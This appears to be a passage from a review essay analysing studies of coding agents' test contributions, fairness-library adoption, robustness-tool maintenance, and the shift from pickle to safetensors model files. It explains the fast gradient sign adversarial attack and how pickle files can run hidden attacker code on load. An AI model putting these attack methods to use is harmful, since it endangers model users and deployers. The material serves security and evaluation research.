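Coding agents have included tests in their pull requests more often over time. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five coding agents. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Most of the rise came from OpenAI's Codex, which first appeared in the data in May and produced more than two thirds of the pull requests in July. The share of Codex's pull requests that included tests rose from 31% to 58%, while the share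 for another agent, Devin, stayed at around a third.

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral et al., 2026) examined Java and Python pull requests from the same dataset. Of the 4,387 that changed testable code, 2,211 (50.4%) changed no tests. This isn't always a fault, since a project's existing tests may already cover the change. Existing tests covered 61.5% of the lines that agents added or changed in Java, but only 27% in Python. When agents also changed tests, coverage of the new code improved in 36% of the Java pull requests and 23% of the Python ones.

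The Python coverage figures look almost too low. Loading a Python file normally runs its import lines and function definitions, even if no test calls the functions. Yet tests missed 58% of the import lines that agents added and 54% of the definitions, so in many cases no test can have loaded the file. Perhaps nobody had tested that code, or some test suites didn't run properly on the researchers' machines. In both languages, error-handling code, which runs when something goes wrong, was tested least. Tests missed more than 80% of these lines, although the Java figure is based on only 43. Many safety mechanisms are code of this kind, so they could easily go untested too.

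Dipongkor and colleagues had no human comparison group, so the 50.4% figure isn't evidence that agents test less than people do. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) found tests in 42.9% of pull requests with agent involvement and 40.0% of those without. Several of the same researchers then ran a much larger study, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), which compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Overall, 60.1% of the agent-supported pull requests and 59.4% of the human ones changed tests.

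These totals partly reflect differences between projects, since some use agents more than others and some test more than others. Among pull requests of similar size within the same repository, the odds of a test change were 1.65 times higher with an agent. If half of a repository's human pull requests change tests, about 62% of its agent-supported ones would. The true difference could be larger, since some of the "human" pull requests probably involved an agent that left no trace.

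In the Java study, however, agents added new tests more often than people did but modified and deleted old ones less often. An old test can keep passing after it has stopped checking anything useful. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour.

### The quality of agent-written tests

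Most of the evidence suggests that agents' tests are about as good as human ones, but the measurements are rough. In the 95 Java repositories they could build, Milanese and colleagues detected no difference between agents and humans in how well they covered their changes to ordinary code. In pull requests that contained only tests, the agents' tests covered 11 percentage points less of the code they exercised than human tests did, but this result is based on 11 repositories. In *Testing with AI Agents*, Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) found a median of two assertions per agent-written test and one per human test across ten TypeScript projects. They concluded that agents improve coverage at least as much as people do, but they could measure this in only three projects, and the average changes were all smaller than a quarter of a percentage point.

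In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) compared about 180,000 agent-written test files with 25,000 human ones. They report that agents tried nearly twice the variety of edge cases (unusual inputs such as zero or an empty list), people wrote slightly more precise assertions, and agents' tests had more features that can make a test pass or fail at random. However, the program that analysed the files recognized assertions in only 7% of the human ones, partly because it missed the plain style used with pytest, a popular testing tool. The researchers concede that this invalidates a direct comparison of assertions.

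They also report that neither people nor agents ever tested a negative number, which would be very surprising in a sample this large. The program probably missed every such test because it searched for a single constant equal to −1, whereas Python's parser represents −1 as a minus sign applied to the number 1.

A more direct approach is to plant small faults in a program and measure the share that the tests catch, called the mutation score. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), the average score was 0.75 for Claude's tests, 0.65 for Cursor's and 0.55 for Codex's, compared with 0.57 for human tests. The agents' tests also had higher line coverage, 76% to 91% compared with 73% for human tests. So Claude and Cursor can write tests that catch more faults than human tests do, at least when asked to.

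However, mutation scores are computed on the assumption that the current code is correct, which limits their use for safety. An agent that writes tests for existing code may derive the expected answers from that code. If a reward has the wrong sign, the agent could assert the wrong sign, and the test would fail when someone fixed the bug. To avoid this, the expected answer has to come from outside the code, such as from a pair of texts that people have already ranked.

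### Whether benchmarks make up for missing tests

A test suite may be the wrong place to look for checks on a machine learning model's behaviour. Developers usually evaluate a model by running an experiment or a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. This can take hours on expensive hardware, so it makes little sense to repeat it for every small change. The results may appear in a paper but not in the test files.

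This is a good reason not to read too much into the low counts. A project with no fairness tests may still have had a thorough fairness evaluation, and the 68% of research projects without unit tests had very likely measured their models' accuracy. But benchmarks can't fully replace tests. A benchmark result applies only to the version evaluated, and a later change to the data processing or a decision threshold can alter the model's behaviour without anyone rerunning the benchmark. An overall score can also hide a large gap between groups, as in the loan example. Finally, the benchmark's own code can contain errors, which developers need unit tests to find.

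The two approaches can be combined. The developers of nupic, one of the 11 projects Openja and colleagues studied, run a set of standard experiments after every change, and the test fails if prediction accuracy falls below a threshold. Openja and colleagues found regression tests, which check that a change hasn't damaged something that used to work, in only three of the projects. Developers could also set thresholds for fairness or robustness scores, perhaps testing a small model after each change and running the full benchmark before a release.

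To learn how common this is, researchers would have to search for evaluation scripts and stored results as well as test files, and then check whether anything runs the evaluation automatically. The practice is probably rare, since Ali and colleagues found that only 54 of the 300 popular projects they studied had GitHub workflows that ran tests of any kind.

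## Who uses fairness libraries and for what

Openja and colleagues found few tests, if any, that compare how a model treats different groups of people. Several free Python libraries, called fairness libraries, provide metrics for this comparison and often algorithms for mitigating bias. The best known are AI Fairness 360, from IBM, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that users still have to put together the audit themselves. They decide which groups to compare, which metric matters and what to do about a bad result.

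### Three definitions of fairness

Take a lender whose model approves or rejects applicants. Let $A$ be an applicant's group, $Y$ the true outcome (1 if the person would repay) and $\hat{Y}$ the model's decision (1 for approval). Most metrics that compare groups belong to one of three families:

- Independence: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$. The model approves the same share of each group.
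- Separation: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$ for both values of $y$. People who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group, and so do people who would default.
- Sufficiency: $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=\hat{y}, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=\hat{y}, A=b)$ for both decisions. Approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group, and rejected applicants would have too.

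A model can meet one definition and fail the others, as in this invented case:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved and would default | 10 | 16 |
| Approval rate (independence) | 50% | 32% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay (separation) | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate among those who would default (separation) | 20% | 20% |
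| Repayment rate among the approved (sufficiency) | 80% | 50% |

The model satisfies separation exactly and fails independence and sufficiency. Tuning it won't remove the conflict. If a share $p$ of a group would repay, and the model approves a share $t$ of those people and a share $f$ of the rest, then the repayment rate among approved applicants is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Separation makes $t$ and $f$ equal across the groups, but the result still depends on $p$, so the two groups' rates will differ whenever $p$ does, unless the model never approves anyone who would default. Even with a library, somebody has to choose which definition to give up.

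Some mitigation algorithms change the data before training. Reweighing, for example, gives people different weights so that group and outcome look unrelated. If the lender trains a new model on the 200 people in the table, 70 of them would repay, and there would be 35 repayers in each group if group made no difference. Group B has only 20 repayers, so each gets a weight of 35/20 = 1.75, while each of the 50 repayers in group A gets 0.7. Other algorithms act during training, by adding a constraint or a penalty on differences between groups. The rest change some of a finished model's decisions, which a developer can do even without access to the training data.

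### From 1,885 repositories to 60

In May 2025, *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* reported no known earlier research on how people use and maintain open-source fairness tools. A few months later, Das, Uddin and colleagues published a study of how these tools are used on GitHub, *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025).

The researchers gathered 23 candidate libraries from research articles, web searches and two curated lists, and kept 13. The ones they dropped included two whose import names match those of unrelated packages, one of which is a blockchain library. In March 2025 they ran two searches for each remaining library, one for import lines and one for any mention of its name in Python code. Together the searches returned 1,885 repositories. The researchers then parsed the code to find imports that it actually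 used, checked the results by hand, and kept 204 repositories.

Two researchers labelled each project's purpose from its description and documentation, and from its code when those weren't clear. They classed 144 projects (71%) as learning or exploration, such as tutorials and toy services. The other 60 had a real task: 32 made predictions, such as whether a business would fail or whether patients would stay in HIV care, 20 analysed data or models, and 8 helped developers build or run models.

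Only 10 of the 60 projects directly used metrics from the three families above. None used metrics for individuals, which check whether similar people get similar decisions, or for subgroups such as older women. The other 50 used what Das and colleagues call utility metrics, a loose category that includes accuracy, counts of false positives and various helper functions. A developer can count false positives in each group and compare them, so some of the 50 probably measured a difference between groups, but others may not have. One project in the wider sample of 204 calls a function that only converts a file of comments, which Das and colleagues note has nothing to do with fairness.

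They don't say how many of the 60 tried to reduce bias, but their percentages by activity (68.2% prediction, 22.7% operation and 9% analysis) fit only one possible total, which is 22 projects. These are the methods they used, with some projects counted in more than one row:

| Stage | Method | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Resampling or reweighing | 11 |
| Data | Transforming the data to hide group membership | 5 |
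| Training | Fairness constraints | 11 |
| Training | Several goals at once, such as accuracy and hiding the group from a second model | 8 |
| Training | A penalty for unfairness | 6 |
| Output | Changing some of the predictions | 8 |

Elsewhere in the study, training methods make up 45% of the total, data methods 38% and output methods 17%. The counts in the table give 51%, 33% and 16%. The study doesn't explain the mismatch, but training methods have the largest share in both sets of figures.

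### How far to trust the count

The initial count of 1,885 includes any repository where a fairness library's name appears in Python code. The researchers reduced it to 204 by removing imports inside comments, imports that no code used, unrelated packages with the same name, and some projects that they excluded on purpose. They don't report how many they removed for each reason, so the drop doesn't show what share of developers who import a fairness library never use it.

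The deliberate exclusion matters most. Das and colleagues removed real applications with only one contributor but kept one-person tutorials, which can only lower the share of real use. If they removed $x$ such applications, the share without the rule would be $(60+x)/(204+x)$, which reaches one half at $x = 84$. That is just 5% of the 1,681 repositories they discarded, so this rule could have greatly inflated the 71% share for learning. If many of the one-person applications are coursework, they should be counted as learning projects rather than removed.

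Some coursework seems to have been counted as real use anyway. The study describes two of its real uses in detail. The first checks for ethnic bias in the use of force by London's Metropolitan Police, and its repository is called CE888-7-SP, which looks like a university module code. The second predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, and its code includes the comment "Is there significant bias in your model for either race or gender?", which sounds like a question set by a teacher. Leaving out notebooks, which mix code with text, also raised the share of real uses. The researchers searched only ordinary Python files, and they say most of the learning projects use notebooks.

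There are errors in the other direction too. One project labelled as exploration looks for racial disparities in US federal sentencing. The 204 include KServe, a platform for running models, and PyCaret, a toolkit for building them. A company that checks fairness through either may never import a fairness library in its own code.

The study also reports that real use is steadily growing. It acknowledges that it has no baseline, and since machine learning repositories in general have multiplied, the proportion that use fairness libraries may be flat. According to the study, GitHub's code search also returns only repositories active within the current year. Older projects that became inactive are therefore missing, which makes recent years look busier. The analysis of trends in metrics and mitigation is older than the rest of the study. It dates from October 2022 and apparently used an earlier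 sample of 84 projects.

The adoption rate is unknown without a count of the machine learning projects that make decisions about people. Still, 60 projects with a real task is a small number for 13 libraries that had about 4,500 stars in total, or 75 stars per project.

### What users could not do

Das and colleagues collected 4,212 issue posts and comments from the libraries' repositories to find out what problems developers face. They sorted these with a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. The largest topics were datasets (33%), requests for opinions (20%) and choosing or preparing a model's inputs (12%). The researchers conclude that developers struggle to define fairness in a given context and often run into installation and troubleshooting problems.

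The data support this only in part. Troubleshooting accounts for 1% of the discussions. The opinions topic includes debates among maintainers, for example about whether Fairlearn should depend on another package. More than half of all discussions come from Fairlearn. Some posts do come from users who were stuck. One asked how to handle several sensitive attributes together, and another asked how two metrics differed. But people who gave up on a library early, or never tried one, are unlikely to have posted.

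Watching people work gives better evidence. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues recruited 11 practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness library. Each built a model from data on about 650 Portuguese secondary school students to predict which of them needed tutoring, then tried Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 while thinking aloud.

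Nine of the 11 participants regarded sex as a sensitive attribute, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring sensitive columns such as sex. That often fails because other columns can reveal much the same information, which none of the seven considered. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category when they saw that the libraries supported it better. Most then copied code from the libraries' examples, and only one thought through what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute would imply.

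The researchers also ran an online survey of 56 practitioners, though fewer answered each question. Of 39 respondents, 32 said they would probably explore a fairness library to learn about the concepts, which fits the large share of tutorials on GitHub. Only 5 of 31 said their organization had a defined process for fairness.

Practitioners may have become more familiar with fairness libraries since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners and reports that few participants knew the libraries before 2022, whereas studies since 2023 describe people who use and adapt them in daily work. Part of that contrast comes from how researchers recruited. The 2022 experiment with the tutoring model, one of the studies cited for the earlier unfamiliarity, accepted only people who had never used such a library.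 Participants are also describing their own work, and those who volunteer for a study of responsible AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

Wider use also does not mean competent use. More than 120 of the reviewed papers found that even people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise. According to the review, Balayn and colleagues found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every metric in a library without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. That would count as use in a search of repositories. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), a more recent interview study, only three participants reported using explicit fairness metrics.

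### What predicts adoption

In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) surveyed 181 people with software skills about why they do or don't use fairness libraries. They used a standard model of technology adoption, in which several attitudes predict the intention to use a tool, and that intention, together with habit, predicts actual use.

The strongest predictor of intention to use a fairness library was the belief that it would help with the job. People one standard deviation higher on that belief were, other things equal, 0.465 standard deviations higher on intention. Habit came next, with a standardized coefficient of 0.323. For actual use, habit mattered far more than intention, which had a coefficient of 0.161. The paper gives habit's coefficient for actual use as 0.543, but the other statistics in the same row imply about 0.45, so the figure may be a typo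 for 0.453. Ease of use, colleagues' opinions and support from the organization had no statistically significant effect.

The result for habit is close to circular, since people who use a library out of habit will naturally report using it often. The result for ease of use seems to contradict earlier interviews, summarized in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), in which practitioners found the tools hard to learn. The likely reason is that Voria and colleagues gave priority to people already familiar with fairness libraries. Most of them had presumably got past the initial difficulty, so we can't learn much from the survey about what stops beginners. The finding about usefulness is more believable, and it points to a problem for these tools, because a fairness check helps with a developer's job mainly when somebody has asked for one. In the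 2022 survey by Deng and colleagues, 22 of 24 people said stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to test for fairness.

### Fairness testing in private code

The count on GitHub may be low because the most sensitive applications are in private code. Banks, for example, don't publish their credit models. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this for US lending, from interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors.

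Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for compliance, and almost all of these institutions had procedures to test models for discrimination. But practice varied a good deal. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests on models with standard inputs because it was confident it could justify them.

But most of the methods were not the ones that fairness libraries were built to spread. A common test was the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. In the example above, it is 32/50, or 0.64. This independence metric requires only the decisions and the groups, whereas separation also requires knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Lenders often don't record race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses.

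When a model failed, most firms tried to fix it by removing one input at a time and retraining. A few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Many avoided the debiasing methods that researchers have proposed. US law forbids lenders to base decisions on race, and firms feared that using race anywhere in a model's development, such as to reweigh applicants by group, would break that law. Black and colleagues think the fear is exaggerated, and most of their interviewees believed that complex models required newer methods.

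Lenders did this testing mainly because regulators might examine them. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and an interviewee who knew the insurance industry saw no regular testing there. So lending is a poor guide to private code in general. The findings may also stop holding for lending, because the federal consumer finance regulator has since removed liability for unjustified disparities from its main fair lending rule. The sample includes no small lenders, and people who work in compliance have reason to describe their programs favourably.

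Public repositories therefore understate how much US lenders test for bias, but they probably reflect more accurately how rarely developers use published mitigation methods. Access to the banks' code wouldn't necessarily change the count of library users much, since lenders can compute an adverse impact ratio without a library.

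## How long fairness and robustness tools stay maintained

Developers who adopt a published safety tool depend on someone to keep it working. Researchers have measured this upkeep for both fairness and robustness tools.

### What robustness tools do and why they decay

Most robustness tools generate altered inputs and check whether a model still gives the right answer. Many also apply defences, such as training the model on altered inputs, or compare several models under the same attacks. The alterations can be ordinary, such as sensor noise or bad weather in a photo, but most tools focus on changes an attacker would choose.

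One early attack, the fast gradient sign method, works out for each pixel of an image whether brightening or darkening it would increase the model's error. It then moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the model's error on it, and $\epsilon$ the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the effect of each pixel on the error. Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of plus or minus 0.01, adds up the results, and picks one of two labels depending on whether the total is above zero. If every pixel moves by 0.01 in the worst direction, the total shifts by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. That may well change the label, though a person would hardly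 notice the difference in the image.

A tool that computes gradients depends closely on the model's framework, usually PyTorch or TensorFlow. When the framework's developers change its functions, the tool may stop running until someone adapts it. Researchers also keep publishing new attacks, some of which break defences that held against older ones, so a tool can be out of date even if it still runs.

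### The 28 robustness tools

Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, studied the upkeep of 28 such tools on GitHub. They started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison and drew 43 search terms from those tools' documentation and code. For each term they took up to ten repositories and ten code results, and found 334 new candidates in total. They kept 17 of these after removing tutorials, scripts for a single paper and other unsuitable projects. The repository search favoured projects with many stars, so little-known tools are probably missing.

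The researchers classed a tool as active if its main branch had at least one commit in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active and 22 were inactive. Microsoft had archived the remaining tool, PromptBench, which made its repository read-only. Using survival analysis, the researchers estimated that the median tool became inactive after 40.63 months, and that 92% of tools were still active after one year and 30% after five.

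The same paper gives a second set of figures, with a median of 34.7 months and 25.5% of tools still active after five years. This median is almost exactly 180 days shorter than the first, 40.63 months, probably because it is measured to a project's last commit, while the first includes the 180 days without commits before a tool counts as inactive. If so, the median tool is developed for a little under three years.

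The later figures are also very uncertain. The 30% corresponds to only about seven tools that lasted five years, and its margin of error runs from roughly 14% to 49%. The survival analysis leaves out PromptBench, one of the shorter-lived tools, whose first commit was in 2023 and last in 2024. The rule also counts only recent gaps in activity, so a tool that stopped for a year and then resumed counts as active throughout, while one that paused seven months before the study counts as inactive even if work resumes a week after the study.

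### Popular tools and maintained tools

Together the 28 tools have about 32,300 stars, and five tools hold two thirds of them:

| Tool | Stars | New stars in 2025 | Last commit | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 6,402 | 221 | 2023 | Inactive |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | 5,784 | 837 | 2025 | Active |
| TextAttack | 3,348 | 332 | 2025 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | 2,936 | 151 | 2024 | Inactive |
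| PromptBench | 2,771 | 319 | 2024 | Archived |

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) was still active, as were four other tools with 413 stars between them. Two of those four come from the same laboratory. The other two date from 2024 and 2025, so they have had little time to fall out of maintenance.

CleverHans, a library for attacking models and testing defences, has a repository dating from 2016 and more than 100 contributors. It has the most stars and watchers (users who asked for updates) of the 28 tools in the study. It had no commits in 2024 or 2025, yet another 221 users starred it in 2025. Across all 28 tools, 64% of that year's new stars went to tools that were inactive or archived by January.

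CleverHans may have become inactive because of a stronger competitor, ART, rather than neglect. In *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?*, Coelho, Valente and colleagues (2020) cite their own survey of maintainers, in which competition of this kind was the most common reason for a project's failure. CleverHans gained more stars than ART in 2019 (972 to 614) but only about a quarter as many in 2025, and it supports 18 attacks to ART's 74. If its users moved to ART, they may have lost little when CleverHans became inactive.

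ART accounts for nearly half of all commits in the 28 repositories, so a lot depends on it. IBM handed it to a Linux Foundation body in 2020, which may protect it if IBM loses interest. Even so, activity has fallen. Maintainers closed 296 of the pull requests opened in 2021, but only 60 of those opened in 2024.

### What separated active from inactive tools

Owotogbe and colleagues compared the five active tools with the 22 inactive ones on 12 measures, most of them covering the previous 24 months. Nine measures differed at the 5% significance level. With 12 independent tests, however, chance alone would produce at least one such difference 46% of the time.

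The researchers therefore applied the Holm correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups were alike. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on until one fails.

| Measure | Median, active | Median, inactive | p-value | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
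| Merged pull requests | 38 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0042 |
| Closed pull requests | 55 | 0 | 0.0012 | 0.0045 |
| Contributors | 7 | 0 | 0.0021 | 0.0050 |
| Closed issues | 16 | 0 | 0.0022 | 0.0056 |
| Commits | 144 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.0063 |
| Commits by the most active developer | 67 | 0 | 0.0067 | 0.0071 |
| All issues | 22 | 2.5 | 0.0184 | 0.0083 |

The first six measures pass. The other six fail, including the total number of issues, forks, and the longest gap between commits.

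Three of the six results are nearly circular because the researchers defined activity by recent commits. Twelve of the inactive tools had their last commit in 2023 or earlier, so they could not have had any commits or contributors in the period. The counts of merged pull requests are also doubtful, because the paper's yearly figures show none for ART in any year from 2019 to 2025.

Half of the inactive tools had at least three issues, and at least half had no closed issues, which suggests that some still had users waiting for help. These data don't explain why some tools stay maintained, and the study's five active tools were probably too few to show why.

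### Fairness tools and a different definition of inactive

The abstract of *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* refers to 50 fairness tools and reports that 53% became inactive within their first three years. In the second set of figures for robustness tools, 46.8% were still active after three years, so 53.2% were not. The two teams defined inactivity differently, so the similarity between these percentages is only weak evidence that both kinds of tool become inactive at the same rate.

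The fairness researchers describe an active tool as one with a commit in the last six months, but they assigned the labels with a classifier trained on data from Coelho and colleagues, who had rejected fixed time limits as arbitrary. That data contained 754 active projects, each with a release in the past month, and 248 projects whose developers had archived them or declared them unmaintained. All came from the 10,000 GitHub projects with the most stars. The active projects had a median of 2,136 commits, compared with 241 for the unmaintained ones. A classifier trained on these examples might label a small fairness tool inactive because it is small, even if someone updated it last week and it therefore met the six-month definition.

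The 53% is also hard to trace. The body of the paper covers 61 tools but doesn't report how many lapsed within three years. It reports only that, at one point in time, 32.2% of tools were active, 62.7% were inactive and 5.1% were archived. These percentages fit a total of 59 tools rather than 61.

Two of the same researchers also worked on a companion study, *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025). It found that 32% of 62 fairness tools were active, this time defined as having a commit within the past year. A one-year rule should normally count more tools as active than a six-month rule, yet the two studies report nearly identical shares, so it is unclear which definition was used for either figure.

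A one-year rule for counting tools as active can be applied, at least roughly, to the robustness tools. Eleven of the 28 had their last commit in 2025, so between 5 and 11 (18% to 39%) would count as active. The 32% for fairness tools falls inside that range. There is no good evidence that maintenance stops sooner for either kind of tool.

### Whether three years is short

Scientific software gives some idea of how long these tools might be maintained. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar six-month rule to 18,247 scientific projects. Over a 15-year window, the projects stayed active for a mean of 6.44 years. The mean was 5.74 years for computer science projects and 3.94 years for code tied to a particular publication.

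These figures shouldn't be compared directly with the 40.63 months, because a few long-lived projects can pull a mean well above the median. But the yearly survival figures for robustness tools imply a mean between 3.2 and 3.6 years over the same window, close to the figure for publication code. That makes sense, since 20 of the 28 tools have an associated research paper. Part of the gap with scientific software in general must come from how projects were selected, because Malviya Thakur and colleagues' sample leans toward larger projects with several contributors.

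Robustness tools don't seem to become unmaintained much faster than popular software in general. Coelho and colleagues followed 2,927 active projects and found that 16% became unmaintained within a year. The median of 40.63 months for robustness tools implies a loss of about 18.5% a year if the rate is steady. The definitions differ here as well, so the comparison is loose. *An Empirical Study on the Survival Rate of GitHub Projects*, by Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, puts the chance that a project survives past five years below 50%, which is compatible with the 30% for robustness tools.

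### Finished tools

A tool can also be inactive because it is finished. Malviya Thakur and colleagues raise this objection to their own rule and report that their findings held when they required up to 24 months of inactivity. This longer period accounts for projects that pause and resume, but a finished tool would also be inactive for 24 months.

An inactive tool has not necessarily failed. AutoAttack, a robustness tool, is a plausible example. It contains four attacks and has had no commits since 2023. Researchers use it as a fixed benchmark for comparing defences, and adding attacks would make new scores incomparable with old ones. Other tools came out of a single research project and may have served their purpose once other people could check the results.

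Even a finished tool needs updates as its framework changes. Owotogbe and colleagues searched the 28 tools' issues and pull requests for terms related to maintenance. "API", the functions one program offers to another, matched 320 of them, and "deprecation", the phasing out of old functions, matched 104. "Changelog" matched 530, nearly all of them pull requests. Some of these may come from bots that propose library updates and paste in the library's list of changes, so the count is a poor measure of human effort.

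The researchers worked from repository records, so nobody knows how many of the 22 inactive tools still work. To find out, someone could install each tool alongside the current version of its framework and run the tool's own tests.

### Citing an unmaintained tool as safety evidence

Suppose a company reports that its image classifier withstood every attack in a tool that nobody has updated for three years. The usual score for this is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under all the attacks tried:

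$$R(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

where $A$ is the set of attacks, $f$ the model, and the term in the sum is 1 if the model gets input $i$ right under every attack and 0 otherwise. Adding an attack to $A$ can lower the score but can never raise it. If the model gets 60 of 100 images right under the old attacks, and a newer attack fools it on 25 of those, its robust accuracy falls from 60% to 35%.

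An unmaintained tool tends to make a model look safer than it is, so a good score from one is weak evidence of safety. It can still show that a model is unsafe, because a model that a 2021 attack fools today is vulnerable today.

Partial breakage is harder to notice. If a tool still runs on a new framework version but computes the gradients wrongly, its attacks will mostly fail, and the model will get the same high score as a robust one. To catch this, evaluators can first run the tool on an undefended model that they know to be vulnerable. They can also gradually increase $\epsilon$, the limit on how much the attack can change an input. Any model should fail when the changes are large enough, so if it doesn't, something is wrong with the test.

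Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that anyone who relies on such results for safety or compliance record the tool's exact version and maintenance status, the date, the framework version and the settings. With that record, someone else can repeat the test. Repeating an old test doesn't cover newer attacks, so evaluators also need to try attacks published since the tool's last update. Only three of the 28 tools were built for large language models, and anyone who cites PromptBench, Microsoft's tool for evaluating such models, would have to cover attacks published since 2024 by other means.

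## The spread of a safer file format for sharing models

A fairness library or robustness tool helps only if a developer chooses to install it, and few developers seem to. Safetensors, a file format for sharing models, has spread much further. Hugging Face released it in September 2022 as an alternative to formats that can run hidden code when someone loads a model. Attackers on Hugging Face's model hub mostly use one of those formats, Python's pickle. By 2026, about nine in ten popular new models on the hub came without a pickle file.

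### Why loading a model can run code

Developers share a model by saving it to a file, which users load on their own machines. Python's built-in tool, pickle, can save almost any Python object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Python carries out these instructions when someone loads the file. Rebuilding some objects requires a function call, so the instructions can import and run functions. Python doesn't check that these functions have anything to do with the model, so an attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or delete files when someone loads the file.

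PyTorch's standard save function uses pickle, which made the format common in machine learning. Confirmed attacks are rare. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) monitored 12,973 models from Hugging Face while they loaded and found 14 malicious ones. Nine gave a remote attacker control of a command line. The other five did harmless things such as printing a message, and their creators were probably testing the method.

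A safetensors file contains data but no instructions. It starts with a short header that lists the name, number type and dimensions of each table of numbers in the model, and the numbers follow. A table of 10 rows and 100 columns of four-byte numbers takes up one entry in the header and 4,000 bytes of data. The loading program only has to copy the numbers into memory.

Hugging Face, Stability AI and EleutherAI, which all develop open models, paid for a security audit of safetensors. According to Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), two consultants spent a week on it in March 2023. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that they found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They found missing checks that allowed one file to be valid in two formats at once, which the developers fixed.

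Because the format is so simple, a safetensors file can't hold a model's architecture or the state of an unfinished training run. Users need to get the model's code from somewhere else. The format also doesn't change how a model behaves after loading, so a model trained to give harmful answers will load normally.

### Files, repositories and downloads

In March 2024, Casey and colleagues took the 4,023 most downloaded model repositories on Hugging Face and identified the format of 22,834 model files from their contents. They classed 13,466 of the files, or 59%, as unsafe, but that group includes ONNX, NumPy and HDF5 files as well as pickle and its variants. Their attack on ONNX worked only if the victim also ran a script that extracted text from the file and executed it, and they didn't try to attack NumPy or HDF5. Their tables imply that about 8,600 files, or 38%, used pickle or a close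 variant, slightly fewer than the 41% that used safetensors.

Counting files can give a very different result from counting repositories or downloads. It gives extra weight to repositories with many files, and large models are often split into dozens of files. Suppose the owner of a repository with one pickle file adds a safetensors copy and keeps the original. Half of the model files are now safe, but the repository still contains pickle, and every download still counts as a download from a repository with pickle. But anyone who loads the model with a recent version of Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running models, gets the safetensors copy.

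Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, counted repositories and downloads. They measured ten times between January 2023 and March 2025, each time including only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In the last measurement, 44.9% of 16,661 repositories contained pickle. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites their data for a rise in monthly downloads of such repositories from 500 million to 2.1 billion in two years. That sounds as if the safer format was losing ground, but most of these downloads came from repositories that offered both formats:

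| Repositories in March 2025 | Number | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|
| With any pickle file | about 7,480 | 2.1 billion |
| With pickle files only | 4,553 | 0.4 billion |
| With pickle and another format | about 2,930 | 1.7 billion |

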